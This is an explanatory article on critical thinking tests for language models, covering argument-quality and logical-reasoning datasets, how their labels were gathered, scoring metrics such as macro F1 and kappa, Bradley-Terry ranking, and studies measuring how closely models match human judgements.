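# Critical thinking tests for language models: argument quality, validity, novelty, legal argument and logical reasoning

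## What are critical thinking tasks, and how are models scored on them?

Critical thinking tasks for language models are tests in which a model judges a piece of reasoning and gives an answer that a program can mark. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in reply to its input. In one task, the model receives two short arguments about school uniforms and picks the better one. In another, it answers a question from a law school admission test by picking one of four options. Researchers take the material from debate websites, a Reddit forum, a law textbook and entrance exams. Exam writers provide the official answers for some tests and online crowd workers provide them for others, so what counts as a "right" answer varies between tests.

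The term "critical thinking" comes from education. *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (Betz, Voigt and Richardson, 2021) borrows a loose definition from that field: "reasonable reflective thinking that is focused on deciding what to believe or do." This is too broad to test directly, so researchers test how well a model handles arguments.

### Arguments and validity

An argument consists of one or more premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion. Betz and colleagues give the example "Jerry is a mouse, therefore Jerry is afraid of cats." The premise is that Jerry is a mouse, and the conclusion is that he is afraid of cats. The premise does not mention cats, so the speaker is assuming that mice are afraid of them. This unstated assumption is the implicit premise. Argumentation researchers also call an implicit premise a warrant when it links a reason to a claim, as it does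 here.

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. The argument about Jerry is not deductively valid as it stands, since Jerry might be a fearless mouse. Adding the premise "All mice are afraid of cats" makes it valid, because Jerry must then be afraid if both premises are true. The new premise may well be false, since a single fearless mouse would refute it, but the argument would still be valid because validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

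Most people would still accept the short version because they know about mice and cats. They treat its conclusion as justified, meaning that the premise supports it by logic, common sense or world knowledge. *Overview of the 2022 Validity and Novelty Prediction Shared Task* (Heinisch, Frank and colleagues, 2022) calls this looser property "validity" and defines it as the degree to which the premise justifies the conclusion. Using the same word for both properties can cause confusion, because deductive validity is all or nothing, while justification comes in degrees and depends on what the judge already knows. New information can also undermine a justification. If we learn that Jerry grew up in a basket with kittens, the short argument looks weak. The completed argument is still deductively valid, though we may now doubt its premise about all mice.

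Heinisch and colleagues also had programs predict novelty, which is how much content a conclusion contains that is related to the premise but not stated in it. "Jerry is a mouse, therefore Jerry is a mouse" is deductively valid but has no novelty.

### Three stages and seven datasets

Critical thinking courses commonly teach students to work through an argument in three stages. Students first identify the argument by finding its conclusion and the reasons for it in a passage. They then reconstruct it by writing out every premise, explicit or implicit, and showing how the premises lead to the conclusion. Finally, they evaluate it by asking whether each premise is correct. In the Jerry example, a student would notice the word "therefore", write down the assumption about mice, and ask whether all mice are afraid of cats. Reconstruction is especially important because the weakest premise is often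 unstated, which makes it hard to question until someone writes it down.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) apply the three stages to language models in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*. They group seven existing datasets as critical thinking tasks and use them to test whether learning to reconstruct arguments helps a model on other tasks, and find that it mostly does.

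| Dataset | Input | Answer format | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20 | Two arguments on the same topic | First is better, second is better, or tie | 4,186 | Macro F1 |
| UKPConvArg2 | Two arguments on the same side of a debate | A judgement between the two, with one or more of 17 reason labels | 907 | Accuracy |
| WebisCMV20 | A Reddit post and a comment that disputes it | Whether the comment changed the poster's mind | 3,546 | Accuracy |
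| ArgsNovel | A premise and a conclusion | Novel or not novel | 520 | Macro F1 |
| ArgRC | A reason, a claim and two possible warrants | One of the two warrants | 444 | Accuracy |
| LegalArg | An introduction to a legal topic, a question and one proposed answer | Correct or incorrect | 98 | Macro F1 |
| ReClor | A passage, a question and four options | One of the four options | 500 | Accuracy |

WebisArgQuality20, UKPConvArg2 and WebisCMV20 all require a model to evaluate arguments, but each defines a good argument differently. WebisArgQuality20 comes from *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers compared pairs of arguments and chose which had the better logical structure, which had the better style, and which would be more useful in a debate. They made 41,859 judgements on 1,271 arguments. According to the documentation from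 Webis (2020), the research group that distributes the corpus, workers could judge either argument better or the two equal.

UKPConvArg2 records why people found one argument more convincing than another. Habernal and Gurevych (2016) built it for *What makes a convincing argument?* from crowd workers' written explanations of their choices, which other workers sorted into labels. In one pair, both arguments support compulsory physical education. One mentions health and teamwork, and the other spells "because" as "cuhz" and cites a death toll. The better argument is labelled as giving more detail and making the reader think, and the worse one as having bad grammar and too little support. In the original experiments, the program was given the winning argument and had to predict only the labels. Ryu and colleagues describe their version as combining a pairwise judgement with label prediction,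 so their scores are not comparable with the 2016 scores.

The answers in WebisCMV20 come from the forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". In *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020) paired comments that earned a delta with comments that did not, choosing ones of similar length from the same discussion. The official answer is therefore based on one person's reaction.

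ArgRC tests reconstruction by having the model choose the missing warrant. The Jerry argument in this format would come with two candidates, perhaps "mice are afraid of cats" and "mice are indifferent to cats". Ryu and colleagues also class ArgsNovel as reconstruction, arguing that nobody can tell whether a conclusion is new without first working out what the premise contains. That is a reasonable account of how a careful reader would do the task, but a program that only compared the words of the premise and conclusion might also get some of the answers right.

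LegalArg draws on both reconstruction and evaluation. Its items come from a textbook on American civil procedure, and Held and Habernal (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 5*, used them for a competition for language models. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) has the widest range. Its questions come mainly from the GMAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. In one question, drivers who choose to use headlights in daylight have fewer collisions, yet laws that make headlights compulsory do not reduce collisions. The correct explanation is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require it. Yu and colleagues classify 11.7% of the questions in their official test set as finding a flaw, 11.4% as finding a necessary assumption, and 11.3% as weakening an argument.

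The collection barely tests identification. The closest tasks are in ReClor, where the model has to find the main conclusion in 3.6% of questions and describe the role of a statement in an argument in 3.2%. The other six datasets give the model an argument that someone has already extracted from the surrounding text. High scores would therefore be weak evidence that a model can find the argument in a rambling newspaper column.

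### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to test a model is to prompt it. A prompt is the text the model receives, in this case an instruction followed by a test item, and the model's answer is the text it generates in response. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few before the test item to give the model a pattern to follow. These examples do not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, so they do not affect the model's answers to later prompts that leave them out.

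Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before the answer, through either an instruction or solved examples that include such steps. These steps can affect the answer because a language model writes its reply piece by piece, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next piece. Researchers can combine chain-of-thought with zero-shot or few-shot prompting.

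Held and Habernal's competition had entries of all these kinds. One team used the open model Mistral-7B zero-shot. A team from UC Santa Cruz got its best results from GPT-4 with few-shot prompts. The team UTSA-NLP used the textbook author's explanations as examples, so that GPT-4 generated a legal analysis along with its verdict. Another team tried prompts that follow a scheme from legal training (issue, rule, application, conclusion) and found that they outperformed both a direct question and an ordinary chain of thought. A score from prompting therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

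Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make the known answers to items in a separate training set more probable. Ryu and colleagues went through each training set three times. When they trained on questions with answers, they based the adjustments on the answers alone, so the model learned to produce answers rather than imitate questions. Their training sets range from 283 items for ArgsNovel to 37,670 for WebisArgQuality20. They discarded many "not novel" items from ArgsNovel to bring its classes closer to balance.

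The kind of model being trained also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests and can take a test straight away. Ryu and colleagues train base models on reconstructed arguments and then on each test's own training set, but they train instruction-tuned models only on reconstructed arguments.

A score after fine-tuning on a test's own training set needs more cautious interpretation than a zero-shot score, because the model may have learned what a particular group of crowd workers tends to prefer, for good reasons or bad. In WebisArgQuality20, the model has probably also seen the test arguments during training. Ryu and colleagues split the dataset at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Each argument appears in about 66 judgements on average, so almost every argument in a test pair will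 also have appeared in training, but in different pairs.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and sampling error

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly, and it means little without a baseline. One baseline is chance level, the average score from random guessing. This is 25% on ReClor, which has four options per item, and 50% on ArgRC, which has two. Another is the constant baseline, the score from always giving the same answer, which depends on how often that answer is correct. The held-out part of WebisCMV20, as Al-Khatib and colleagues published it, has 3,554 comments, of which 1,838 have a delta and 1,716 do not, so always answering "delta" would score 51.7%. Ryu and colleagues removed very long items and tested on 3,546, too few removals to change that figure much.

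LegalArg is much less balanced. A textbook question usually has several wrong answers and only one right one, and Held and Habernal made every proposed answer a separate item. Of the 98 test items, 73 have the official answer "incorrect" and 25 have "correct". A program that always replied "incorrect" would be right on 74.5% of the items (73 / 98) without reading the questions.

Macro F1 exposes it. The calculation uses two quantities for each class of answer. Precision is the share of the model's uses of an answer that are right. Recall is the share of the items with that official answer that the model finds. F1 combines them:

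F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "incorrect", the constant program has a precision of 73 / 98 = 0.745 and a recall of 73 / 73 = 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.745 × 1 / 1.745 = 0.854. For the answer "correct", it finds none of the 25 items, so its recall is 0. Its precision is undefined because it never gives this answer, and by convention its F1 counts as 0. Macro F1 averages the two F1 scores without weighting them by class size, which gives (0.854 + 0) / 2 = 0.427, or 42.7 on a scale of 100.

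The choice of metric affected how entries ranked in the competition. Of the twenty entries on Held and Habernal's official leaderboard, thirteen had lower accuracy than the constant baseline, but all twenty beat it on macro F1. One entry had 72.5% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 48.3, while another had 63.3% accuracy and a macro F1 of 60.0. Held and Habernal ranked the entries by macro F1, which is the sensible choice when one answer is three times as common as the other.

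However, beating the constant baseline on macro F1 is easy. Guessing by coin toss on LegalArg would correctly label about half of each class and score roughly 47, above the constant baseline's 42.7. On ArgsNovel, where 56.5% of the test items are "not novel", the constant baseline scores 36.1 and random guessing scores about 50. Random guessing is therefore the fairer baseline for tasks with two possible answers. On WebisArgQuality20, which has three possible answers, random guessing scores at most about 33, so a score of 40 there is further above chance than a score of 50 on ArgsNovel.

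Whichever metric is used, scores on small test sets are subject to large sampling error, because a different sample of possible test items would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). A model with 75% accuracy has a margin of 8.6 percentage points either way on the 98 items of LegalArg, and of 1.3 points on 4,186 items. Macro F1 on LegalArg is even less precise, because half of it depends on the 25 "correct" items, each of which changes the recall for that class by four points.

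Ryu and colleagues have each model answer every item eight times and average the results, because the models choose their words partly at random. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in the replies but not in the choice of items. To estimate the effect of item choice, they use a bootstrap, drawing new test sets at random from the existing items, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the difference between two models 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 18.3 for one gain of 11.3 points on LegalArg, and from 0.9 to 2.4 for a gain of 1.6 points on WebisArgQuality20. Neither gain is likely to be due to the choice of items alone, but the true gain on LegalArg could be modest or very large. The LegalArg interval may still be too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the 98 items as independent. Some of them can be rival answers to the same textbook question, and a model that misreads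 the question may get them wrong together.

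## What makes one argument better than another, and who decides?

Argumentation theorists usually divide the quality of an argument into three parts. Logical quality is how well the premises support the conclusion, rhetorical quality is how well the argument persuades its audience, and dialectical quality is how much it helps people settle a disagreement. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed the theories and combined them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions: overall quality, the three parts above (which they call cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness) and eleven sub-dimensions.

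| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | An argument does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logical) | Local acceptability | its premises are worth believing |
| | Local relevance | its premises bear on the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together give enough support for the conclusion |
| Effectiveness (rhetorical) | Credibility | it makes the author worth trusting |
| | Emotional appeal | it stirs emotions that open the audience to the argument |
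| | Clarity | its language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary |
| | Appropriateness | its style suits the issue |
| | Arrangement | it presents the issue, the reasons and the conclusion in the right order |
| Reasonableness (dialectical) | Global acceptability | the audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, and the way they are put |
| | Global relevance | it helps to resolve the issue |
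| | Global sufficiency | it answers the objections that one could expect |

Someone might argue for school uniforms by saying, "My brother cried at the school gate every morning because the other boys laughed at his shoes. Bring in uniforms, and no child will cry like that again." This could easily persuade a meeting of parents because it is clear, moving and easy to believe. But its cogency is poor because the premise, though acceptable and relevant, is about one boy's shoes and cannot support a claim about every child. It also does badly on global sufficiency because it doesn't address the cost of uniforms or the fact that children can mock each other's phones or haircuts instead.

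A well-made argument can also fail to persuade. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss an argument against the death penalty that starts from the premise that everyone, including a murderer, has an inalienable right to life. They find its logic sound and its language clear, but point out that a reader upset by a particular murder case might reject the premise. Even the logical part of the taxonomy therefore requires a judgement about what people can reasonably believe, and researchers have to choose who makes that judgement.

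### Rating arguments one at a time

The most direct method is to show judges a single argument and ask for a score. Wachsmuth and colleagues first tried this on 20 online comments, with seven of the paper's authors as judges. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha did not exceed 0.22 on any dimension of argument quality. They then improved the guidelines and had three annotators score 320 arguments from debate websites on a scale from 1 to 3. Even for the two annotators who agreed most on each dimension, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

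At least two of the three annotators gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. Three people picking at random from three scores would produce a majority 78% of the time, so the agreement is less impressive than these figures suggest.

Rating scales are part of the problem, since one annotator's 2 may be another's 3. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, avoided this by asking a yes/no question. They collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics for IBM, mostly from crowd workers. Ten annotators per argument said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech on the topic, regardless of their own opinion. The score is the share of "yes" votes, with more weight given to annotators who usually agree with the others. It measures how usable an argument is in a speech. For example,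 "i think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09 out of 1.

Agreement on this question averaged only 0.12 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa). Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason, because agreement was 0.83 when the annotators said whether each argument supported or opposed the topic. Gretz and colleagues tested how stable the scores were by splitting the ten votes on each argument into two sets of five and scoring each set separately. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.42. By the standard formula for pooling more judges, the correlation between two panels of ten would be about 0.59 (2 × 0.42 / 1.42). The average scores are therefore partly reliable, but a new panel would rank many arguments differently.

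The choice of raters may also matter, because debaters and the general public could reasonably differ on what belongs in a speech. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) reports that members of debate clubs rated an earlier IBM dataset, while crowd workers, who presumably represent the general public better, rated the larger one.

### Choosing between two arguments

Judges usually find it easier to compare two arguments than to score one. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) built the dataset UKPConvArg1 from arguments in 16 online debates. They paired each argument with every other argument on the same side of the same debate. Using arguments from the same side made it harder for workers to simply vote for their own opinion. Five workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs, choosing the more convincing argument or calling the two equal,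 and wrote down a reason. Their instructions were not to judge whether the claims were true. A statistical model then estimated the right answer from the five votes, weighting them by each worker's estimated reliability.

The resulting label shows only that one argument is better than the other, which may itself be very bad. The argument for compulsory physical education that spells "because" as "cuhz" lost to the one about health and teamwork, but four of five workers preferred it to one that mostly attacked rich children.

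Habernal and Gurevych also checked whether the choices fit a single ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. They set aside the ties, which left about 400 pairs per topic, and discarded about 35 of these because each would have created a loop, such as C beating A. The 11,650 pairs in the cleaned dataset are consistent because the inconsistent ones were removed.

Habernal and Gurevych labeled the reasons behind these choices for UKPConvArg2. They split the workers' explanations into short statements, and 776 workers sorted 26,000 of them by answering a series of questions, without seeing the arguments. Other workers then saw the original arguments with two sets of labels, one genuine and one partly altered, and picked the genuine set 82% of the time. The labels are therefore reasonable descriptions of the arguments, but they record how people justified a choice, which may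 differ from what swayed them. By far the most common label is that the winning argument has more detail, more reasons or better reasoning.

### How WebisArgQuality20 was made

Gienapp and colleagues wanted separate labels for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality without the expense of judging every possible pair. They searched for 20 topics in a collection of 387,606 arguments from debate websites and found 1,610 different texts. Crowd workers flagged 339 as not being arguments, including jokes, insults and messages that only accepted a debate. That left 1,271 arguments, about 64 per topic.

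For each topic, they divided the arguments into eight groups and arranged the groups in a ring. They compared every argument with the others in its own group and with all those in the two neighbouring groups. With eight arguments in a group, that is 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 comparisons for each argument. This method required comparing about a third of all possible pairs.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) gives the total as 13,952 pairs. Only one crowd worker judged each pair on each dimension, so nobody can calculate how well the workers agreed. The main safeguard was to hire only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on the platform.

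Gienapp and colleagues tested whether arguments in UKPConvArg1 could be ranked with fewer comparisons and votes. For topics with 32 arguments, they kept 23 comparisons per argument and one vote per comparison. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from all pairs and all five votes per pair. Single votes are therefore good enough for ranking, at least if the aim is to reproduce the ranking a larger crowd would give.

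The workers answered three questions that were simpler than the taxonomy, about an argument's logical structure, its style and its usefulness in a debate. An argument can have a good logical structure but false premises, and a text that is useful for winning a debate may not help resolve it. So the three labels are best read as lay impressions related to cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness.

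### From choices to a ranking

To combine the choices, Gienapp and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument i a positive strength γᵢ, and the probability that a worker prefers argument i to argument j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of comparisons. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

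Suppose workers compare argument A with B three times and B with C three times. A beats B twice, and B beats C twice. If C has strength 1, B must have strength 2, because 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. A must then have strength 4, because 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3. The ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time (4 / 5), although nobody compared them. In the same way, the model can rank all the arguments when workers have compared only a third of the pairs.

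The model also works when choices contradict each other. Suppose there are four arguments and one worker judges each pair. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. No ranking fits all six choices, because A beat B, B beat D and D beat A. With equal strengths, the probability of these results would be 0.5⁶ = 0.016. The best fit gives A and B a strength of 3 and C and D a strength of 1, which raises the probability to 0.5² × 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.026. A and B share first place, and D's win over A has a probability of 25% under this fit.

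Gienapp and colleagues added an imaginary argument with one win and one loss against each real one, which keeps the strengths finite. Without it, an argument that won every comparison would have no best-fitting strength, because a higher value would always fit better. They also allowed for ties with a parameter θ, which makes the probability that argument i beats argument j equal to γᵢ / (γᵢ + θγⱼ), where γ is again a positive strength. If θ is 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. Ocampo and colleagues instead count a tie as one win for each side.

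The statistical model reduces the effect of odd votes, but Ryu and colleagues' critical thinking test does not, because it uses the individual choices as the official answers. In the example with four arguments, such a test would mark a language model wrong for preferring A to D, even though A is stronger when all six votes are considered together.

### Recording who changed their mind

A third method is to observe whether an argument persuades someone, as the deltas in WebisCMV20 record. Al-Khatib and colleagues gathered 65,169 discussions from the ChangeMyView forum and, for this task, used those in which the poster awarded at least one delta. This label is attractive because it comes from a reader whose own opinion was at stake, while a crowd worker only guesses at what is convincing.

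However, the label reflects the reader as much as the comment. A poster may have been wavering already, or may have given the delta to the first of several comments that made the same point. In Al-Khatib and colleagues' experiments, personality traits inferred from the debaters' earlier posts predicted deltas slightly better than the words of the discussion (60.5% against 57.7% accuracy). Neither figure is far above chance, but the comparison suggests something outside the argument affects the outcome.

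### Is a convincing argument a good one?

Habernal and Gurevych defend persuasion as the measure because they consider it the main goal of argumentation. They also argue that theoretical standards describe ideal arguments and fit poorly with what people post online. Persuasion also overlaps with logic. Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of the workers' reasons and found that people often praised facts, examples and coherent explanations. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' data, cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81, although the same annotators scored both, so a good general impression of an argument could have raised both scores.

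There is no obvious group of experts to appeal to either. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes earlier annotation work in which even experts found the three main dimensions hard to assess, and crowd workers did about as well.

The case for normative standards, which concern how people ought to reason, starts from the fact that bad arguments can persuade people. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite an old question from the philosophy of rhetoric about whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. On the second view, a fallacy is still a fallacy even if it persuades everyone. For example, one worker preferred the "cuhz" argument because it "uses statistics", but its figure of 112,000 deaths has no source, and workers had been instructed to leave truth aside. A teacher of critical thinking would want students to ask where the number came from.

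Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether presentation alone can change how convincing people find an argument. They had GPT-4o rewrite arguments to be more or less emotional while keeping the content, and asked people to compare them with other arguments on the same side. People's judgments stayed the same in over half of cases. When judgments changed, stronger emotion more often made an argument more convincing than less. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, but the result suggests that convincingness depends largely on content and partly on features that don't affect the logic.

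Persuasion also varies with the audience. UC Santa Cruz's *The Persuasion and Personality Corpus* profiled 637 people and found that emotional arguments changed the beliefs of conscientious, open and agreeable people more than those of others. If an argument's quality is just its persuasiveness, the same argument can be good for one reader and bad for another. One proposed compromise defines a convincing argument as one that would persuade all reasonable people, but somebody still has to decide who is reasonable. Theorists have also questioned whether persuading all reasonable people is possible or even necessary.

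The normative side has the better case for a test of critical thinking. Critical thinking is meant for deciding what to believe, which includes resisting bad arguments that are persuasive. A model could learn to predict deltas from what sways people, whether or not the arguments are good. Persuasion labels are still useful evidence, since reasons and facts do persuade people, but a high score on them does not show that a model can tell a sound argument from an appealing one.

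Both sides have to deal with disagreement among judges. Researchers usually treat it as noise and look for the true answer behind it, but they can also treat it as information about the argument and its readers. Wachsmuth and colleagues lean toward the second approach when they conclude that some dimensions are particularly subjective and that researchers therefore need to model the target audience. In their data, one argument for banning plastic water bottles received scores of 1, 2 and 3 for effectiveness. An average of 2 would hide the possibility that the argument works very well on some readers and not at all on others.

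The way researchers combine annotators' votes can determine whose judgement counts, even if nobody discusses that choice. Gretz and colleagues compared their weighted average with a method that estimates a single true label, and found that the single-label method pushed most scores towards 0 or 1. They preferred the average because it preserves intermediate scores. But the average also gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the rest, so it treats a minority with consistent but unusual standards much like careless workers.

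Some disagreement is certainly noise, because people misread texts and click the wrong button. Separating noise from real differences of opinion requires several judgements on the same item, and preferably some knowledge of the judges. UKPConvArg1 has five votes and written reasons for each pair, so researchers can at least look for patterns. WebisArgQuality20 has one vote per pair on each dimension, and that vote could reflect a view nearly everyone shares, a matter of taste or a mistake. If several more workers judged even a few hundred of the same pairs, researchers could make a first estimate of how often each occurs.

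## How closely do models match human judgements of argument quality?

WebisArgQuality20 has only one vote per pair on each dimension, so a model's score on it shows how often the model agrees with a single person's vote on each pair. In 2026, Ocampo and colleagues measured this agreement for twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 7 billion and 104 billion parameters. Ocampo and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. GPT-3 and PaLM 2 had judged some aspects of quality well, but GPT-3.5 had ranked arguments worse than models trained specially for the task.

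### Twelve models on WebisArgQuality20

Each model compared the arguments in all 13,952 pairs and answered "A", "B" or "Tie", once each for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The zero-shot prompt was a plain question about which argument was stronger in that respect. The few-shot prompt added three solved examples on the same topic, one for each answer. Ocampo and colleagues chose clear cases as examples, with the two arguments either far apart or almost level in the human ranking.

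The third prompt, labelled chain-of-thought, turned the sub-dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy into questions and told the model to think step by step. But the model could output only its final answer, so this prompt mainly tested whether longer instructions help.

Llama-70B with few-shot examples did best, agreeing with the worker on 52.9% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have scored 46.9%, and only 10 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt beat that. The table shows results for some of the combinations, averaged over the three dimensions. The last column gives Spearman's correlation between the model's ranking of the arguments and the human one.

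| Model | Prompt | Agreement with the worker | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Few-shot | 52.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama-70B | Chain-of-thought | 52.4% | 0.47 |
| Llama-70B | Zero-shot | 52.3% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Zero-shot | 50.8% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Few-shot | 49.6% | 0.36 |
| Always "A" | None | 46.9% | 0.12 |
| Mistral-22B | Zero-shot | 42.9% | -0.09 |
| Random answers | None | 35.8% | -0.01 |
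| Mistral-7B | Chain-of-thought | 22.4% | 0.21 |

Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to derive the human ranking and Llama-70B's ranking from pairwise choices. The two rankings have a Kendall's correlation of 0.33, so they put about two-thirds of pairs of arguments in the same order. Llama-70B agreed with the workers at almost the same rate on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality (between 52.8% and 53.0%).

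A model can have higher agreement with workers than another model but lower correlation, as the two Mistral models show. Mistral-22B chose "B" about 90% of the time, so it matched many workers by luck, but its answers gave almost no information about which arguments were better. Mistral-7B answered "Tie" on most pairs, which workers seldom did, so its agreement was very low. But its few definite choices gave some information, and its ranking was better than Mistral-22B's.

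Ties also lower Llama-70B's agreement with workers. With few-shot examples, it called a tie in only 0.6% of rhetorical comparisons, while workers did so in 17.6%, so it got nearly all the ties wrong. When the worker preferred one argument, the model agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Because each pair received only one vote, nobody knows how much better a model could do. The rankings from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but neither exceeds 0.48 with the human ranking. One possible reason is that single votes are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. Another is that the models share preferences that people don't have. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that different models may capture complementary aspects of quality, but their data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

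They also ran every model three times and took the majority answer. They call the models stable because the three runs gave three different answers in at most 7.75% of cases. This test is lenient, since a model can change its answer often without giving all three possible answers on the same pair. Mistral-22B with few-shot examples, which produced the 7.75% figure, gave the same answer in all three runs on only 35% of pairs.

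Several other models, including Llama-70B with few-shot examples, gave the same answer in every run for all 13,952 pairs. This is surprising, because Ocampo and colleagues used a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random. Even if a model gave its most likely answer 99% of the time, its answer should have changed between runs on about 3% of pairs (some 400). The runs may have used the same random numbers, in which case the identical answers are little evidence of stability.

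### A problem with the reported kappa

Ocampo and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. A program that always answers "A" has a kappa of zero, because all of its agreement is expected. Yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44 for this program, depending on the dimension, and describes Llama-70B's kappa of 0.49 as moderate agreement.

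These values cannot be ordinary kappas. They imply an expected agreement of about 7%, which is far too low for three possible answers. For logical quality, workers answered "A", "B" and "Tie" on 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of pairs, and Llama-70B did so on 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. The expected agreement is therefore

0.446 × 0.647 + 0.410 × 0.314 + 0.144 × 0.038 = 0.423

With an observed agreement of 0.530, kappa is (0.530 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423) = 0.19. The other two dimensions give nearly the same result. Researchers conventionally call a value this low "slight" agreement. The paper gives no formula for its version of kappa, so it is unclear why its value differs from this one.

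A smaller problem is that the raw agreement figures may be somewhat too high. Always answering "A" should agree with the workers exactly as often as they answered "A", but the paper reports a figure about four points higher on every dimension. Comparisons between the figures are probably safer, and by that measure the best model agrees with the workers six points more often than a constant answer does.

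### Matching one person and matching the majority

A model can look much better when researchers compare it with the majority view of human judges. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how persuasive another model's arguments were. To check one of these judges, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the researchers recruited 288 people. Each person saw 10 pairs of arguments from a pool of 50 pairs and chose one argument from each. All the arguments supported a ban on single-use plastics.

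Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs. Most of this gap arises because the model was compared with a majority, while people were compared with other individuals, so it is little evidence that the model understands people better than they understand each other.

Suppose that 67% of people prefer the more popular argument in every pair. Two people agree if both choose it or both reject it, which happens 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time, the figure that Bamberger and colleagues found. One person agrees with the majority more often, 67% of the time, because individual quirks and mistakes largely cancel out when about 58 people vote on each pair.

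The model's 72% should therefore be compared with about 67% for a person. The figure for a person assumes that every pair split people by the same margin, and it would be a little lower if some pairs split them more evenly than others. With only 50 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the model could easily be no better than a typical person. Under the same assumption, it would agree with a randomly chosen individual about 58% of the time, barely more than another person would.

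Bamberger and colleagues also report that the model matched or exceeded a person's alignment with the rest of the group 84.1% of the time. This figure includes ties, which occur whenever the model and the person choose the same argument. An ordinary person in the model's place would score about 78% in the example above. The study provides good evidence that GPT-5-mini can stand in for one more participant on this topic, but much weaker evidence that it judges arguments better than people do.

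Expertise does not necessarily make judges agree more. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts compared legal arguments by different models and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%). Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as did the language models used as judges. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, and neither expert did. One expert put Gemini 3 Pro last. The model judges' rankings seem to reflect something the experts did not consider important, although two experts who disagree so often are not a very reliable standard.

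No published study appears to compare the newest frontier models, those from the second half of 2026, with human labels of argument quality. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not the latest versions. Newer models may well do better, but testing them against labels from single workers would understate the improvement. If people split 67 to 33 on every pair, even a model that always identified the more popular argument would agree with a single worker only 67% of the time.

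### Scoring critical thinking in student essays

Trained judges with a detailed scoring guide can agree much more closely. In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2026), Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues had seven postgraduate students score 500 argumentative essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. The students rated each essay at one of five levels on six subskills, such as using counterarguments and avoiding logical fallacies. In practice rounds, four of the students reached an alpha of 0.57 to 1.00, depending on the subskill.

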